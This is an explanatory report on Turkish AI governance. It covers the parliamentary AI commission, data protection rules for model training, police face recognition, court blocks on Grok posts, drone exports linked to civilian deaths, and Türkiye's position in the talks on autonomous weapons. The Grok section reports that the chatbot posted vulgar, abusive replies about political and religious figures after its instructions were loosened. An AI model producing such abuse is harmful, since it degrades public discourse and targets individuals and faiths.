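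At that meeting Mehmet Ali Çelebi, a member from İzmir, read out the 2021 strategy's targets for jobs and GDP and said the commission should find out how many had been met (official transcript, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025). The commission held 13 meetings over four months, most on a single theme such as health, ethics, education or law. It heard ministries, regulators, academics, civil society groups and the four big accounting firms, visited universities and TÜBİTAK, and held a summit for about 370 people.

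The commission paid less attention to free expression. At its last meeting, on 13 May, the opposition member Sevilay Çelenk said that committees generally turned down the experts her party proposed, according to TBMM's transcript. She suggested that the commission could have heard Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who documents internet censorship. She also called for a law to make algorithmic transparency a duty and for human oversight of automated decisions, and said recent laws on online speech were worrying.

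The commission's draft report ran to 860 pages. *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that it recommended an AI law written for Türkiye instead of copied from abroad, a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission on advanced technology. It also proposed banning systems that manipulate people into doing things they would not otherwise do. *Türkiye's digital independence* (Özdemir, 2026), a supportive column in the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, also lists an ethics council and a National AI Security Strategy. The Turkish word for "security" in the strategy's name, *güvenlik*, also means "safety", so the name alone does not make clear whether the strategy would deal with unreliable models, foreign attackers or both.

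It was less clear whether Türkiye needed new liability rules. Gün + Partners' *Works on Artificial Intelligence in Türkiye*, a law firm's summary of the hearings, records the view that existing law could handle harm caused by AI, with gaps mainly in the rules for processing personal data and using public data.

The Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects (TMMOB) published an eight-page critique of the commission's report on 1 April 2026. TMMOB (2026) objected that the report set new goals without establishing how many of the 2021 targets had been met, a question Çelebi had raised at the first meeting. It suspected that the commission had repeated recommendations to reach a round 100. It complained that the report proposed a confusing number of new institutions without defining the powers of the main one, the AI authority.

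TMMOB also objected that the commission treated AI mainly as a source of productivity and neglected job losses, pressure on wages and the conditions of people who label training data. It said the report offered no solution for Turkish manufacturers, such as carmakers, whose products will have to meet EU rules on AI. These are substantial gaps, but TMMOB has an interest of its own. It wants the legal power to set standards for AI products, inspect them and approve them, which would give its member chambers a large new role.

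The industry ministry lists the commission's report as a source for the 2026–2030 plan, but the plan does not create the single AI authority, which remains a proposal.

Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026) reports that Dönmez again proposed the authority and the security strategy on 15 September 2026, when warnings from AI executives had set off calls to halt the technology. In a written statement carried by the state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, in *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*, he accepted that the danger was no longer theoretical, because AI agents can now act with little human supervision. But he said the goal was to build the capacity to develop AI safely, not to stop it.

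### What data protection law asks of a developer

For now, a developer is more likely to be subject to Law 6698, the data protection law, than to any AI rule. The law applies only when a system processes personal data, but training a model on text from the internet almost always involves doing so. In November 2025, KVKK, the data protection authority, published a guideline explaining how the law applies to generative AI.

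A developer must first identify who decides why and how the data are used, because that party has most of the duties. It may be the model's maker, the company that builds a product on the model, or both. Each use then needs a legal ground, and a page being public does not automatically provide one. The law allows the use of data that people have made public themselves, but KVKK limits this to the purpose for which they made the data public. The developer must also inform people, collect no more data than it needs, protect the data and respond to requests for correction or deletion. Deletion is difficult for a trained model because it has no separate record to erase. Sending personal data to a server abroad is subject to further rules on transfers.

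The guideline is not binding, as CMS notes, and KVKK cannot fine a company just for ignoring it. In 2026, it can fine a company up to about 17 million lira for breaking Law 6698. That is a modest sum for a large platform, which helps explain why the January 2026 bill would base fines on a share of turnover instead.

### Face recognition

Law 6698 gives extra protection to biometric data such as face templates, but Article 28 exempts public bodies that process data under legal authority to protect national security, public security or public order. Most police use of face recognition would fall under that exemption, so KVKK has little authority over it. The statute on police powers lets officers take and store photographs and fingerprints, but it was not written for software that scans crowds for faces.

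The Turkish police run a network of city cameras, many of which read number plates automatically. There is little documentation of how far they also identify faces. During the protests after Istanbul mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu's arrest in March 2025, lawyers and journalists reported that police had used face recognition to trace demonstrators from footage. The police have not published the system's rules or error rates, and there is no well-known ruling by a court or KVKK on its use in public places.

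The clearer decisions concern employers. In 2022 the Constitutional Court found that a municipality violated an employee's rights by using fingerprints to record attendance without a sufficient legal basis. The same reasoning would count against a municipality that scanned its workers' faces, but it doesn't settle what the police may do in the street.

### The Grok orders

The authorities have moved faster against AI-generated speech. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions to permit politically incorrect answers. Turkish users then got vulgar replies from it about Erdoğan, the Prophet Muhammad and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic.

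On 9 July the Ankara chief prosecutor's office opened an investigation on its own initiative and asked a criminal court for an access ban. The court agreed and sent the order to the telecom regulator, the Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), to carry out. Many outlets described this as a nationwide ban on Grok. One of them, the independent news site Bianet, quoted the prosecutor's statement and also noted that the chatbot was still working.

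Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* reported that the court had blocked only some of Grok's content. Akdeniz put the number of blocked posts at about 50. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said there was no total ban but that the government would impose one if necessary.

Enforcing even the narrow order depends largely on X, which can hide individual posts from users in Türkiye. Connections to the site are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that someone is visiting X but not which post they are reading, and it can only block the whole site.

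The authorities relied on laws that make it a crime to insult the president, Atatürk's memory or religious values, with sentences of up to four years. According to Akdeniz, the court ordered the block to protect public order. Article 8/A of Law 5651 also allows blocking on that ground. In urgent cases under that article, according to Yalçın, BTK's president can order a block at a ministry's request and must submit it to a judge within 24 hours. The block lapses if the judge has not ruled within 48 hours. Bill 2/3358 would give BTK a separate emergency power over AI content that threatens public order or election security.

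Akdeniz called Türkiye the first country to censor Grok. Critics of the insult law say the authorities often use it to silence dissent, while the government argues that it protects the dignity of the presidency. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that a conviction for insulting the president had violated freedom of expression and that Türkiye should change the law. The Grok posts are harder to defend, since they were crude abuse and xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts. But "public order" is a broad ground, and a court could use it just as easily against a chatbot's accurate but unwelcome answer about a politician.

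A second order, in September 2025, targeted Grok's account on X. It is unclear whether X withheld the account in Türkiye.

Law 5651's list of offences that justify blocking includes crimes against Atatürk's memory but not insult. Bill 2/3358 would add insult. Öztürk submitted the bill two weeks after the first Grok order, if CBC Law's date is right. The July investigation had raised the question of whom to prosecute when a chatbot produces an insult. Under the bill, it would be the user who asked for the insult, and possibly the company that trained the model.

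## Drone exports, more autonomous aircraft and the weapons talks, 2021–2026

The TB2's losses in Ukraine did not hurt its sales. Baykar's exports rose from $661 million in 2021 to $1.2 billion in 2022, according to Baykar, and to $1.8 billion in 2023. They stayed at $1.8 billion in 2024 and reached $2.2 billion in 2025. In recent years about 90 percent of the company's revenue has come from abroad.

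By 19 November 2026 Baykar had signed export agreements with 37 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akıncı, a larger, twin-engined armed drone, according to a company statement carried in Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026). Many countries bought both, so the total was 40. A year earlier the figures were 36 for the TB2, 16 for the Akıncı and 37 in total. The total rose by three but the TB2 gained only one buyer, so at least two of the new customers seem to have ordered something else.

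A country that has agreed to buy drones may not have received them yet. Oryx (2021) still named Albania, Kuwait and Romania as future operators of the TB2 in a list that it has since updated. It gives 2022 as the delivery year for Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Togo and Poland. Shephard's *Akinci* describes two ways of selling the larger Akinci: industrial partnerships worth billions in the Middle East, and quick deliveries of standard models in Africa.

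The Saudi order of 2023 is the best-known partnership. Baykar called it Türkiye's largest defence and aviation export contract at the time, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states*, but did not disclose how many Akıncıs it covered. The deal includes technology transfer. Saudi Arabia had already agreed in 2021 to build another Turkish drone, Vestel's Karayel-SU, under licence. Contracts with known prices are much smaller. Poland agreed in 2021 to pay about $270 million for 24 TB2s, and Kuwait's 2023 contract was worth about $370 million. Baykar has also built a factory near Kyiv that Russia has attacked. In 2025 it bought the Italian aircraft maker Piaggio and formed a joint venture with Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company.

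### Export licences and civilian deaths

Under Law 5201 of 2004, a Turkish company needs permission from the Ministry of National Defence to export controlled military goods. The buyer normally signs an end-user certificate, promising not to pass the weapon on without Türkiye's consent. The government does not publish its licence decisions or their conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any contract limits how a buyer may use the aircraft.

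In a statement to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Türkiye (2025) said it belonged to all export control regimes and called the Arms Trade Treaty a key instrument. Türkiye had signed the treaty in 2013 but had not ratified it by the time of the statement, so it was not bound by the treaty's duty to refuse exports that carry an overriding risk of war crimes. The export control regimes have not limited sales much either. Under one of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime, members should by default refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Akıncı can carry up to 1,500 kilograms much farther than that. But each government makes the final decision, and the United States has loosened its own interpretation of the rule since 2020.

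Investigators have linked Turkish weapons to several strikes that killed civilians. On 7 January 2022 a drone dropped three bombs on a school compound in Dedebit, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where displaced families were sheltering. Human Rights Watch counted at least 57 dead and found no evidence of a military target. Fragments matched the MAM-L, a small laser-guided bomb made by the Turkish company Roketsan and carried by the TB2.

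The same organisation investigated three strikes by Burkina Faso's military between August and November 2023. The strikes hit two markets and a funeral and killed at least 60 civilians. State television had broadcast drone footage of the attacks, which leaves little doubt that the military was responsible, but it said they had killed Islamist fighters.

In Somalia, Amnesty International identified MAM-L fragments from strikes on a farm on 18 March 2024 that killed 23 civilians, 14 of them children. The Somali government said it had killed al-Shabaab militants in the area. It is unclear whether Somali or Turkish crews flew the drones. Amnesty wrote to both governments before publishing and received no reply. There is no public sign that Baykar or the Turkish government has investigated any of these cases.

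The TB2 is remotely piloted, so in each case a person watching a video feed presumably chose the target. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected these people, but conditions on the export licence might have, if Türkiye had been willing to stop supplying spare parts and bombs to buyers who did not comply.

### Foreign limits on parts

Other governments have withheld components to try to influence how Turkish drones are used. The early TB2 relied on the MX-15D, a Canadian unit that combines cameras with a laser for marking targets. Canada suspended exports of the unit in October 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and cancelled the permits in April 2021.

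ASELSAN, Türkiye's largest defence electronics company, was already developing CATS, a replacement for the Canadian camera, so Canada's suspension only sped up the change. Baykar carried out a firing test with a CATS-equipped TB2 in November 2020, within weeks of the suspension. Oryx lists CATS on Mali's and Djibouti's TB2s, and the Canadian camera on those of Poland, a NATO member. By the time Canada eased its restrictions in early 2024, it had lost most of its leverage over who could buy a TB2.

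The Austrian manufacturer Rotax said in 2020 that it would stop supplying engines for the TB2, and the Turkish company TEI offered one of its own. In December 2020, the United States sanctioned the SSB because Türkiye had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) describes the Kızılelma, Baykar's jet-powered combat drone, as part of an effort to depend less on foreign suppliers. Shephard lists supply-chain independence as one reason the Akıncı sells. But that independence is incomplete, because Baykar designed both drones around Ukrainian engines.

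### What the newer aircraft do by themselves

The Akıncı can take off, cruise and land without a pilot's input. Baykar also advertises software that helps the aircraft navigate without satellite signals and picks out possible targets in its sensor data. As with the TB2, a crew on the ground still decides what to attack and releases the weapon.

The Kızılelma also has a ground control station, linked to the aircraft by direct radio or satellite, according to Army Recognition's *Baykar to deliver first Kizilelma unmanned fighter jet to Turkish Air Force*. Its best-documented autonomous function is formation flying. In December 2025 two prototypes flew close together using what Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA PERFORMS FORMATION FLIGHT USING SMART FLEET AUTONOMY* (2025) calls an "autonomous combat pilot", then patrolled a route set in advance. Formation flying is a hard control problem, but it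 doesn't involve choosing a target. Baykar says that Kızılelma fleets will one day also carry out autonomous interceptions, which can end in a decision to shoot.

Less information is available on how the Kızılelma fires its weapons. On 29 November 2025, its radar found and tracked a jet-powered target drone off Sinop, and the aircraft shot it down with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) describes each step but does not identify who gave the order to fire. Baykar's *Historic trial for Bayraktar Kizilelma* describes an earlier trial in which the aircraft locked on to an F-16 and passed the jet's position and speed to the missile under its wing for a simulated shot. These tests show that the radar, data link and missile work together, but not that the software could tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly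 one or an airliner, since everyone involved knew what the target was.

The main tests, with the results as Baykar reported them, were:

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | First flight | Completed |
| 24 April 2023 | Close formation with an Akıncı | Completed |
| 8 October 2025 | First weapons tests, with Tolun and Teber-82 bombs | Direct hits |
| 29 November 2025 | Gökdoğan missile against a jet-powered drone | Target hit |
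| 27 December 2025 | Two Kızılelmas in autonomous formation | Completed |
| 20 May 2026 | Autonomous formation with Italian M-346 jets | Completed |
| 13 July 2026 | JET-230 supersonic missile against a surface target | Target hit |
| July 2026 | First bomb releases from the internal weapons bay | Completed |

The internal bay matters because bombs hanging under the wings make an aircraft easier to see on radar. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026) records that the aircraft still carried the July missile under its wing. None of the tests involved an opponent jamming the aircraft's links or shooting back, the conditions that drove the TB2 from the front in Ukraine.

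Baykar delivered the first three Kızılelmas in November 2026, though it had planned to start early in the year. It said Türkiye was the first country to bring an unmanned fighter into service. Al-Monitor notes that China put its GJ-11, a jet-powered combat drone, into service in 2025, so Baykar's claim holds only if the GJ-11 is not counted as a fighter. The first known export order, under an agreement signed in May, is for 12 aircraft for Indonesia, with deliveries from 2028 (Janes, *SAHA 2026*, 2026).

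Baykar has put image recognition into smaller weapons too. Its website lists a communication range of more than 70 kilometres for the Kemankeş 1, a miniature cruise missile, and "Artificial Intelligence Supported Optics" for guidance. That phrase could mean that the missile searches for targets by itself, or only that it compares what its camera sees with a picture an operator has loaded.

The state-controlled companies' hardware is further along than their AI. ASELSAN's cameras and radars are in service. It also leads work on Steel Dome, a network meant to connect the country's air defences and use AI to help operators rank threats. ASELSAN delivered the first parts in August 2025, but there are no public results for the AI. HAVELSAN has demonstrated ground robots and small drones working as a team under human command. The SSB finances and buys much of this technology, including drone swarms.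 Demonstrations at exercises are little evidence of what Turkish units use in operations.

### Türkiye at the weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

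In its 2025 First Committee statement, Türkiye said it was committed to "meaningful human control" as one of the principles that should guide military AI. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the expert group's final session, it set out what it would accept in a legal text, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

That evening Türkiye accepted the draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons as a description that would not limit what states might agree later, and offered no definition of its own. The chair had just explained that this wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system that picks its own targets from a general class, but not one sent against a particular group that soldiers have already identified. The wording would therefore cover the Kargu-2 if it can select people by itself, even if STM's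 customers always kept an operator in charge.

The draft's provisions on human control called for limits on an attack's duration, area and types of target, a way to switch the weapon off, and assurance that only a human could change its targets and mission, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Türkiye said that references to control and judgment created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a human had approved beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

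The 2025 and 2026 statements are compatible only if "meaningful human control" can mean approving a mission in advance. Few states would object to autonomous navigation, but self-protection is less clearly defined, since it might mean releasing decoys or firing at an approaching aircraft.

Türkiye added that the word "must" in the draft restated duties that each state already had under its own treaties. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and it said that accepting the text did not make such reviews a duty under customary international law. It asked that nothing in the report restrict research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data. It also repeated its "consistent position" that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

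Türkiye was ready to join the consensus with those reservations, and the group adopted its report the same day, as its chair later told the Review Conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026).

Türkiye has taken a similar line at the General Assembly, abstaining on its resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which passed by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree that* (2025) lists the 42, which include 16 NATO members but not Türkiye. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that more than 70 states supported negotiations by the end of the expert group's March 2026 session.

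The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without launching formal negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed talks on a set of rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while campaigners also blamed the United States. As Türkiye had asked, the talks continue in the CCW, by consensus, with no commitment to a treaty.

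There is some evidence that arms exports shape this position. Türkiye's reservations about industry, source code and training data protect manufacturers more obviously than they protect soldiers. A strict treaty could also hurt future sales. Baykar presents autonomous patrol and interception as the next stage for the Kızılelma, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could cover the Kargu-2.

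But Baykar earns most of its money from remotely piloted drones, which the treaty under discussion would not restrict. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden are large arms exporters, yet they joined the call for negotiations, as did Pakistan, which operates the Akıncı. Türkiye was also reluctant to accept new duties under humanitarian law when states adopted Additional Protocol I in 1977, decades before Baykar had an armed drone to sell. And because Türkiye's own forces use these weapons, it would have a military reason to avoid new limits even if it exported nothing. Exports therefore explain the clauses about industry better than they explain the opposition to a treaty.
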